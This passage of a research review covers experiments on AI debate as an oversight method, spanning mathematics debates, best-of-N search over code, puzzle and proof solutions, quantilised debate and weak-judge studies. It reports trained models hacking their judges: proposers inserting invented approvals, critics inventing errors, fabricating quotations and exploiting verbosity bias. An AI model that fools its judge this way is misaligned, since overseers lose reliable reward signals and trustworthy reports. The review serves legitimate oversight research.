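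MATH questions also have definite answers that are easy to check. Wells and colleagues have not yet tested debate training on the research tasks that interest them, which often lack such answers.

### Whether it matters that the judge is misled

Wells and colleagues suggest that if developers care only about the quality of proposals, they might accept a protocol in which the critic is dishonest and the judge becomes less accurate. Kenton and colleagues are also willing to let the critic lie if this makes the proposer's first answer correct and aligned, because they would keep only that answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt.

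One experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports this view. They told a proposer to give wrong answers and a critic to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The proposer learned to ignore its instructions, while the critic kept inventing errors. The judge became less accurate than in ordinary debates, but proposer accuracy peaked at about the same level as in those debates. However, the critic had to keep its critiques short. In their preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed.

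A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable only while the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the run by Wells and colleagues, the proposer kept improving, which suggests that the judge did. But the critic's reward tends to shrink this difference, because when the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the critic has far more to gain by attacking the correct ones. If the critic always won, the judge would reject every answer and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

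Developers might not notice in time that the critic is misleading the judge. They cannot measure the two acceptance rates on questions without known answers, and a falling win rate for the proposer could mean either a better critic or a more gullible judge. Wells and colleagues suggest mixing in some questions with known answers and checking the judge on those, but the critic's tactics might work differently on the other questions.

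If developers accept a misled judge, they also can't use debate for some other purposes. Buhl and colleagues' safety case, for example, relies on debates to check finished research papers, and a judge that rejects most correct work would be little use for that. Self-play adds another risk, because the model that writes the proposals has also practised making false accusations. Wells and colleagues measured only whether the model's answers were correct and left its honesty for future work.

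## Mathematics debates in which the judge held up

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported mathematics debates in which a critic was trained against the judge, and the judge's MCC stayed stable long after it had begun to fall in consultancy. The result depended on a rule that kept critiques short. Carro and colleagues consider the experiment the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but they still regard judge hacking as an open problem.

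### One model in two roles

The same model played both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each role. It was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and had already learned to imitate example responses. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. Kenton and colleagues chose this pair because they expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the training of the next.

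The questions came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half were for training and half for testing. On its own, the judge answered 66.7% of the test questions correctly. The players started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In consultancy, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In debate, it also read a critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal by the proposer. In every format, the judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The researchers also trained the model with a verifiable reward to estimate how well a perfect judge would do.

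The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each transcript. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. Six verdicts for the proposer, for example, gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging eight verdicts cuts the noise from independent random errors by almost two-thirds, but it doesn't reduce systematic errors.

Both players could reason privately at any length before writing. Solutions had no word limit, but critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and a player that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

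For each question, the training method picked one turn of the debate at random. The model wrote the earlier turns once, then wrote several versions of the chosen turn, and the debate continued from each version to a verdict. The model learned from the differences in reward between these versions. Because the turn was picked at random, about half of debate training was on solutions and half on critiques. In debates with a rebuttal, only about a third was on solutions.

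### Accuracy with and without a critic

In consultancy, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. MCC declined steadily as the proposer learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The decline after the peak can't be explained by the proposer improving, so it is good evidence of judge hacking.

In debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy rose more slowly, then levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of falling. The rise was slower partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. The critic kept the judge's verdicts from getting worse, but there is no sign that it made them better than they were at the start.

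Peak accuracy on held-out questions was 72.6% in consultancy, 74.7% in debate and 77.3% with the verifiable reward. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between consultancy and the verifiable reward (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has a higher peak than consultancy at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one question as independent, when these tend to succeed or fail together.

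The comparison uses three consultancy runs with different random seeds, four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, and one run with the verifiable reward. The researchers used the same held-out answers to find each run's best point and to measure accuracy there, so all three peaks are probably a little too high.

They consider the levelling-off more important in practice than the extra two points. A developer that needs the judge cannot measure accuracy itself, so it cannot tell when to stop training. With consultancy, it would probably train past the peak and end up well below 72.6%, whereas training for too long did much less harm with debate.

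A win rate can stay stable while both players improve at the same pace, so the researchers had players from neighbouring stages of one training run debate each other. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against a given proposer only until about 25%. After those points, neither player clearly improved, and there was no sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had warned about in 2018. The judge may have held up partly because the critic stopped getting better at attacking it.

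### What the unopposed proposer learned

In consultancy, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge, adding remarks to its solutions as if the judge or an absent critic had already checked and approved them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% almost all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

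One of these solutions concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile during the day, in order. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the afternoon's letters. Including these cases brings the total to 704 orders.

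The proposer followed its wrong answer with a long series of invented approvals, including a statement that the critic "can't find flaws". The judge restated the argument, called it sound and accepted the answer.

The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, although the judge itself never changed. It repeated the proposer's steps and accepted unjustified claims, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language. In every set-up that Kenton and colleagues tried, a proposer without a critic learned to hack the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add a safeguard.

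Such tricks also spread easily from one question to another. With the verifiable reward, the model scored much better on training questions than on held-out ones, but the difference was much smaller with a judge. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training questions to a fifth, this contrast grew, and consultants learned faster how to win the judge's verdict on the training questions. They suggest that a proposer may be able to exploit an error in the judge on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the proposer habits that it then uses everywhere.

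### How the critic argued

Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Some critics had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others had instructions to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both kinds ended up arguing the same way because they earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

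The critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers could be complex. These complaints occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower limit of about 3.62 for an intermediate quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach that limit. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that a certain equation has only one real solution at this value, although the problem requires three. The judge checked the point and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic falsely claimed that the proposer had mishandled a special case in a correct solution. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

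The proposer still took shortcuts when it faced a critic and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks consultants learned. Kenton and colleagues do not know why debate kept the judge's verdicts stable. Inventing an approving critic may be of little use when a real critic speaks next. A specific objection may also give the judge a reason to check the mathematics instead of repeating the solution.

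### Why critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers attribute the critic's dominance to the order of play. The critic responds to a finished solution and can adapt its attack, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will stand up to any attack. They see some merit in this, because it pushes the proposer towards overwhelmingly convincing solutions. But even with the limit in place, many critiques used bold type and capitals and described flaws as catastrophic and irrefutable. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols unless developers restrict the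 players.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked and gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers report no results for limits between 150 words and no limit, so it is unclear how much more a critic could write before it took over.

The critic can reason privately at any length, but the judge sees only the final 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error or why it matters. The judge could then accept a flawed solution that a longer critique would have exposed. This problem is probably worse outside competition mathematics. For example, Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate on long coding sessions, where one attempt can run to millions of tokens and a critic may have to connect events that are far apart.

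A word limit also guards against only one of the judge's biases. If a better critic discovered that the judge defers to confident claims about well-known theorems, it could make such a claim in 20 words. Developers would have to notice that problem and then write a different rule for it.

### A weakened judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues expected extra turns to help a judge more when it cannot solve the problems itself. To test this, they removed Flash Lite's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. MCC then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst in consultancy. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had shown no advantage because the judge was already holding up.

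The debates were less impressive than these scores. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in capitals. Its valid points were usually that the proposer had copied something incorrectly. The judge was easily swayed when the proposer gave no rebuttal. Rebuttals also contained capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was one.

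In one such debate, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. The researchers call the better verdicts a tentative sign that extra turns help, but neither player behaved as the researchers had hoped.

The rebuttal both added a turn and gave the proposer the last word, and the experiment does not separate these effects. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic had the last word and learned to save its attack for the end. Extra turns may therefore help only when the proposer can answer the final attack.

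With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained the proposer to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a low level slows learning.

The formula from Rad and colleagues in the previous section shows how this could happen. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If one ignores the division by σ, the share of wrong answers left after training depends only on the starting share and the sum of J over the training steps. Suppose one judge's J starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.01 at each step, while another's starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.001.

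| Training steps | Sum of J, better judge that declines quickly | Sum of J, worse judge that declines slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 18 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |

The first judge trains the proposer faster, but its J reaches zero at step 60, and after that it rewards wrong answers more than correct ones. By step 100, the proposer has lost almost half of its progress. The judge that started out worse has by then trained the better proposer. With the first judge, accuracy rises and then falls, as it does in consultancy.

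This is only an illustration. The researchers' own evidence for the suggestion comes mainly from comparing two set-ups that differed in both debate format and judge.

### A critic trained on the right answers

In the main debates, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic could improve further, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. In one version, the critic classified each solution as correct or incorrect and earned reward for being right. In the other, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

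The critic learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy, including on held-out questions, but it learned to convince the judge much more slowly. This suggests that the judge limited how much debate could achieve here, whereas in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, the debaters held human judges back more.

The evidence is indirect because the rewards in the two versions measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared. The researchers think the judge may have kept its first verdict whatever the critic said, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to give a clear training signal. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by collecting repeated verdicts on the same solution with and without a true critique. The critique would hardly change the average verdict in the first case, and verdicts would vary widely between attempts in the second.

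The critic improved slowly, whereas a critic with no word limit had easily won over the same judge by getting it to reject everything, which requires no knowledge of mathematics. Here the critic had to learn which verdict was right and how to argue for it, with only the judge's response to guide it. The researchers conclude that convincing a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than exploiting its weaknesses.

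The rule that only the final answer counts may have made this harder. A flawed argument can still end in the right answer, so accepting the critic's objection does not settle the judge's vote. The judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much more work than checking one step. In recursive debate, the judge has to settle only one simple claim.

### Instructions to mislead, frozen critics and other designs

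Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give wrong but convincing answers. At first the proposers followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. One wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in a solution the judge could read. Later they ignored the instruction and solved the problems. With the normal judge, their accuracy peaked at about the usual level, and debate kept its advantage over consultancy. Consultants told to mislead took longer than ordinary consultants to hack the weakened judge, apparently because they spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction.

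It seems to have been easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding a deliberate error. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on models that learned to be deceptive through training.

They also tried several other ways to reduce hacking, none of which worked:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than ordinary consultancy, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.
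- Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the decline afterwards was steeper. The researchers speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.
- Debates that allowed a draw, and debates against a frozen critic, did no better than consultancy and sometimes worse.

They infer from the last result that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. A frozen critic cannot adapt when the proposer discovers what the critic overlooks. However, these runs were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising the critic in its best-of-N experiments.

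### Why the two mathematics studies differ

Wells and colleagues found that the judge became less accurate as the critic trained, while Kenton and colleagues found no such decline. The table lists the main differences between their experiments.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Has anyone varied it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Little, as the players had nearly mastered the questions | Considerable, for both solutions and critiques | No |
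| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Any length | No |
| Players | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | No |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the players' own starting model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, normal or weakened | Yes, in both studies |
| Length of critiques | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues in preliminary runs |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first three differences and add that they updated all the model's parameters. They think Wells and colleagues restricted the players' reasoning because the questions would otherwise have been too easy.

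How often solutions are wrong plausibly affects what the critic learns, because an honest critic can win only when the solution is wrong. About a quarter of solutions were still wrong near the end of the Google DeepMind debates, so an honest critic could still win fairly often. Limits on the critic's reasoning may also matter, because a critic with little room to look for a real flaw has more reason to bluff.

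But the preliminary runs, which had no word limit, suggest that these differences were not decisive. If those runs used the same models and questions, they also had strong players, unrestricted reasoning and plenty of wrong solutions to criticise, yet the critic still dominated. The word limit on critiques is therefore the difference in the table with the best evidence that it mattered.

Wells and colleagues blamed judge hacking on the critic's one-sided reward and on the critic speaking last. The Google DeepMind debates that ended with the critique had both features, so these features do not always lead to hacking. However, the runs without a limit fit Wells and colleagues' prediction that the same rules would cause trouble with other models and tasks.

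It is less clear whether a word limit would have helped the judge in the other experiment. A 768-token critique is roughly 570 words, so a 150-word limit would have cut much of the repetition. But a critic needs only a few words to assert flatly that a solution is incomplete, and the Llama judge might still have believed it. Short bluffs easily swayed the weakened Flash Lite judge. Nobody has yet rerun Wells and colleagues' debates with shorter critiques, which would be the most direct test.

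Both studies found that a weaker judge was easier to hack, but Wells and colleagues varied the judge's strength by replacing it with another model, while Kenton and colleagues restricted how one model could respond. The amount of training may also have differed. Google DeepMind reports progress as a percentage of each run instead of a number of steps, and its questions and training algorithm are private, so outsiders cannot easily compare the optimisation pressure or repeat the experiment.

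In both studies, the judge and the players were language models with broadly similar training, and the questions had definite answers. A human judge might have quite different weaknesses, and persuasive arguments may be harder to resist on questions of judgement or taste. Kenton and colleagues want to study such questions next. They suggest training smaller players against a small judge and using a more powerful model's verdicts as a proxy for the correct answers, much as Gao and colleagues did with reward models.

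## Best-of-N search: optimising the proposer and the critic separately

In both sets of mathematics debates, one model learned both roles, so the proposer and the critic changed together. This makes it hard to tell how much a stronger critic adds beyond having a critic at all. Arcadia Alignment varied the two separately in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated a large pool of solutions and critiques without training any model, then calculated what would happen if each player chose more or less selectively from it.

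### Searching a tree of debates

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. In longer debates, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters' model and costs about $500 per question, while judging costs about $3.

The judge reads each finished debate and answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the solution is correct. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two words:

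score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. Best-of-N requires a ranking, and plain yes-or-no verdicts would leave many solutions tied.

The calculation starts at the last turn and works backwards:

1. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals with the highest scores.
2. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest scores.
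3. The proposer favours the solutions that score best against this critic.
4. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the solution it selects is correct.

The number of draws, n, sets how selective a player is. If a pool contains N outputs ranked from 1 (worst for the player) to N (best), best-of-n selects the output with rank r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the top output has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with 20. The researchers can therefore change either player's n without generating new outputs. This method takes account of what the opponent writes, unlike the best-of-N selection by Khan and colleagues.

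The critic's choice of critique can change which solution wins. In an invented example, solution A is wrong and solution B is correct. The first critique of A is vague, while the second gives an input on which A fails.

| Solution | Score after first critique | Score after second critique | Score with unoptimised critic | Score with best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
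| B (correct) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.625 |

An unoptimised critic uses each critique half the time, so A has the higher score. A best-of-2 critic draws twice, with repeats allowed, and keeps the more damaging critique. It therefore uses that critique three-quarters of the time, which gives B the higher score. If the proposer also uses best-of-2, it selects the higher-scoring solution three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy is then 25% against the unoptimised critic and 75% against the optimised one, compared with 50% for a proposer that chooses at random.

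If the scores were the same but A were correct and B wrong, the optimised critic would reduce accuracy from 75% to 25%. A more selective critic improves the proposer's choice only if its most damaging critiques lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of correct ones.

### Code, puzzles and proofs

The researchers used 28 questions from three collections. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, and a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. miniF2F-Lean asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The judge did not have access to the tests or the proof checker.

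In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts. They then moved the proposer from best-of-1 to best-of-20.

| Task | Proposer optimised against the judge alone | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with extra thinking |
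|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Win rate fell, accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further | Debate did better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further | Debate did better |
| miniF2F-Lean | Signs of judge hacking | Win rate fell, accuracy rose | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Extra thinking did better |

On LiveCodeBench, a proposer that picked the programs the judge scored highest did worse than one that picked at random. Best-of-20 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2, so a weak judge can start to mislead selection under very light optimisation pressure. The same method worked well on ARC-AGI-1, where the judge's scores predicted correctness better.

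Debates use more text than a single solution, so the extra computation might have explained the gains. To test this, the researchers gave proposers without a critic a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but on two of them it still fell as selection against the judge increased. Debate still did better than longer thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more, and the researchers suspect that those problems mainly require a long chain of reasoning.

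The paper does not explain why rebuttals hurt on Lean. Perhaps the judge could not check a confident defence of a faulty proof, such as a claim that a certain lemma exists in Lean's library. The instructions forbade the proposer to concede in its rebuttal, even if its proof was faulty.

The broad pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. It also held on LiveCodeBench when the judge could reason before answering. Reasoning raised the judge's accuracy noticeably only when there was no critic, and it helped less than adding the stronger model's critiques and rebuttals.

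### A more selective critic made no detectable difference

On all three tasks, the gain in proposer accuracy came from having a critic. Increasing the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-10 had almost no effect, and the same was true of optimising the rebuttal. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of optimising the critic was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly positive when the proposer was also highly selective, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish this from no effect.

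The effect of optimising the critic varied between questions. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the more selective critic was better at finding a specific input that made the program fail, and the judge found such counterexamples very convincing.

One of these questions describes a walker who starts at the centre of a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of moves the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula that fitted the one example it checked. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula fitted them too, so the judge still gave the solution a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of one step each, for which the formula gives 6, and put the right answer at 4. After reading this critique, the judge gave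 the solution a score of zero.

The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and from there the walker needs four more moves on average to reach the other. The critic had found a real counterexample but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. A critic trained on verdicts like this one might learn that an invented counterexample works as well as a real one.

On another question, optimising the critic lowered accuracy. The program was wrong, but even the most selective critic could not find an input that made it fail. It proposed several cases, worked through them and found that the program handled them correctly. The researchers had turned off Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning to save money, so the judge read these failed attempts. They think a judge that has read several false alarms will distrust a real flaw the critic finds afterwards. A critic that could search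 privately might benefit more from optimisation.

### Why the null result does not settle the matter

Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a benefit from optimising the critic. Its method cannot reliably detect small effects, partly because the estimates get noisier as N increases. Best-of-10 concentrates so much probability on the top few of 50 critiques that the estimate is about as precise as an average over ten critiques. With best-of-20, it is about as precise as an average over five.

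The small number of questions also adds noise. If the effect of optimising the critic varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average over ten questions would have a margin of error of about nine points. That would hide a two-point improvement, the size of the advantage of debate over consultancy that Kenton and colleagues measured.

Some of the questions may also have been too easy. With a critic and a rebuttal, selection brought accuracy close to its maximum on two of the three tasks, so a better critic could add little. At low levels of selection, the proposer's samples limit accuracy. If 30% of solutions are correct, best-of-2 finds a correct one at most 51% of the time, even with a perfect judge.

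Finally, the proposer may not have been optimised enough to require a better critic. An unoptimised critic could be adequate until the proposer starts finding mistakes that the critic overlooks. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards at best-of-20, but the researchers did not increase N enough to see whether accuracy would fall, or whether a stronger critic would prevent that.

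The comparison also favours the unoptimised critic, because a solution's score against that critic is its average over all 50 critiques, which removes most of the luck in any single one. In the invented example, the two solutions average 0.70 and 0.65, but if each received one random critique, either could score higher. A follow-up in the comments on the experiment found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had a minimal effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. An unoptimised critic that writes only one critique per solution, as it might in training, could be considerably less useful.

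This may help explain why Kenton and colleagues found, in preliminary runs, that training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one. The proposer in those runs also kept learning, whereas best-of-N leaves the proposer's abilities unchanged. An ordinary critic could therefore be good enough for a light search but fail over a long training run. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Training a proposer against a frozen critic on LiveCodeBench would be a more direct test, especially if researchers measured whether an early gain later disappeared.

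### Tricks that best-of-N cannot spread

Best-of-N chooses among answers to one question at a time, so a trick that wins on one question cannot spread to others as it can in reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment calls the use of such tricks on every question "universal judge hacking" and lists it among the effects its method cannot measure.

Training can amplify a behaviour far more than best-of-N can. Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely, because each draw has only the original chance of producing it. If one solution in a thousand contains a fake approval from the judge, at most 2% of the solutions that best-of-20 selects will contain one, however well the trick works. In the consultancy runs by Kenton and colleagues, training spread this kind of impersonation of the judge to about 90% of solutions. A best-of-N experiment on the starting model could have missed the problem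 almost entirely.

Best-of-N can also underestimate what a critic might learn, because it can select a good counterexample only if the model already produces one occasionally. Arcadia Alignment regards success with best-of-N as necessary, but not sufficient, for a protocol to work in reinforcement learning. Calling it necessary seems too strong for the critic, since training could teach the model to find counterexamples that were missing from the original samples.

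The researchers argue that best-of-N works as an early test because it raised win rates by more than 20 percentage points and was enough to produce judge hacking. One step of reinforcement learning uses a similar number of samples but changes the model far less. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce similar curves of true quality against the proxy's score. They expect the direction of their curves to carry over to training better than the accuracy levels, but caution that the relationship is less simple with two players. They plan to compare their results with full training runs.

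### Quantilised debate

Since judge hacking grows with optimisation, another option is to limit optimisation. A quantiliser starts from a trusted way of acting, such as imitating what people normally do, and ranks possible actions by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often the trusted method would choose each action. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it follows the trusted method, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring action.

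Jessica Taylor developed the idea of quantilisers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of unlimited optimisation with a system designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as probable as the trusted method would. If the trusted method causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000.

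A 2026 experiment applied this to a new version of the 2018 digit game. It divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, classified the image from only four of them. As in 2018, the judge was trained on random cells and then kept fixed. In consultancy, the proposer named a class, such as "7", and picked all four cells. In the two-turn debate, the proposer named a class and picked two cells, then the critic picked the other two to make the judge less confident in that class. The critic did not have to name a class of its own.

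The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). A second, "whitened" version of each set removed simple statistical differences between the classes, so the judge could only use more complex patterns.

To vary a player's strength, the experimenters had it choose at random among its k best moves. With k = 1, it played perfectly, and with the largest k, it picked cells at random. They always let the proposer name the class with the best expected score, because randomising the class would have made many answers wrong needlessly. So even the weakest proposer names the class that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. On MNIST, this class is correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the judge's choice from four random cells.

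The table gives proposer accuracy against the frozen judge. In the last column, both players choose among the same number of moves, at whichever setting gives the highest accuracy.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength | Two-turn debate, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
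| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

Consultancy became less accurate as the proposer grew stronger on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points. Debate's accuracy changed much less. But even at the strength where it did best, debate was less than three points more accurate than a proposer that relied on random cells. The experimenters conclude that the critic mainly kept the proposer away from rare combinations of cells that fool the judge, and did little to bring out better evidence. When they trained the judge on the cells the players chose and showed it the proposer's class, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

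The experimenters also varied the two players' strengths separately. In two-turn debates, a stronger critic made the proposer slightly more accurate on all six sets of images, but it made the judge less accurate. The judge had more trouble naming the class from the cells alone because half the evidence came from a critic trying to mislead it. The proposer did better because it considered the critic's best reply before choosing a class, and the true class was usually the hardest for the critic to undermine.

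This experiment could detect small effects because it calculated every possible move on 10,000 test images. An effect of similar size could easily go undetected with Arcadia Alignment's ten programming questions. The images also made random evidence unusually useful, because four random cells give some information about which digit an image shows. A few random lines from a book rarely answer a particular question about it, so weakening the players on a task like that would also remove the skill needed to find relevant evidence. The players could not make false statements, so the experiment does not show whether quantilising would protect a judge from a critic that invents errors.

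## Weak judges marking code, logic and mathematics: what the judge must be able to check

A critic's objection improves the verdict only if the judge can use it well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when this happens with five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They did not train the players or select their arguments, so the results show what a judge gains from an unoptimised critic, but not how it would perform with an optimised one.

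### A critic that may agree

The proposer writes a solution. The critic says whether it agrees with the solution and gives its reasons. It can choose either position but must then keep to it. Both players then make two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, so the players have no hidden information to reveal.

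Elasky and colleagues compared this debate with three simpler formats. In the first, the judge reads only the problem and the solution. In the second, open consultancy, it also reads the proposer's defence of the solution. In the third, it reads the solution and the critic's opening statement, with no further speeches.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the grid puzzles in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer is correct if every cell matches. Working alone, the debaters could solve 60% to 74% of the tasks. The judges could solve 52% to 65% of the programming problems, but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

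The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. With the same four counts as in the formula for MCC, it is the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Suppose again that 60 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 50 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an F1 of 0.83 for correct answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.79. A judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.38.

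Unlike MCC, macro-F1 scores a guessing judge differently depending on how many answers it accepts. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses scores 0.50 when it accepts 50% of answers and 0.40 when it accepts 90%. A commenter worried that this could favour debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more answers. The researchers replied that, for the larger Qwen pair in the table below, judges that guessed but accepted as many answers as the real judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference of about 0.01 explains little of the measured difference of 0.14.

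### When the critic classifies answers better than the judge

The table gives each judge's macro-F1 in the four formats. The last column gives the score for the critic's own decision to agree or disagree, calculated from the published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate | Critic itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
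| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
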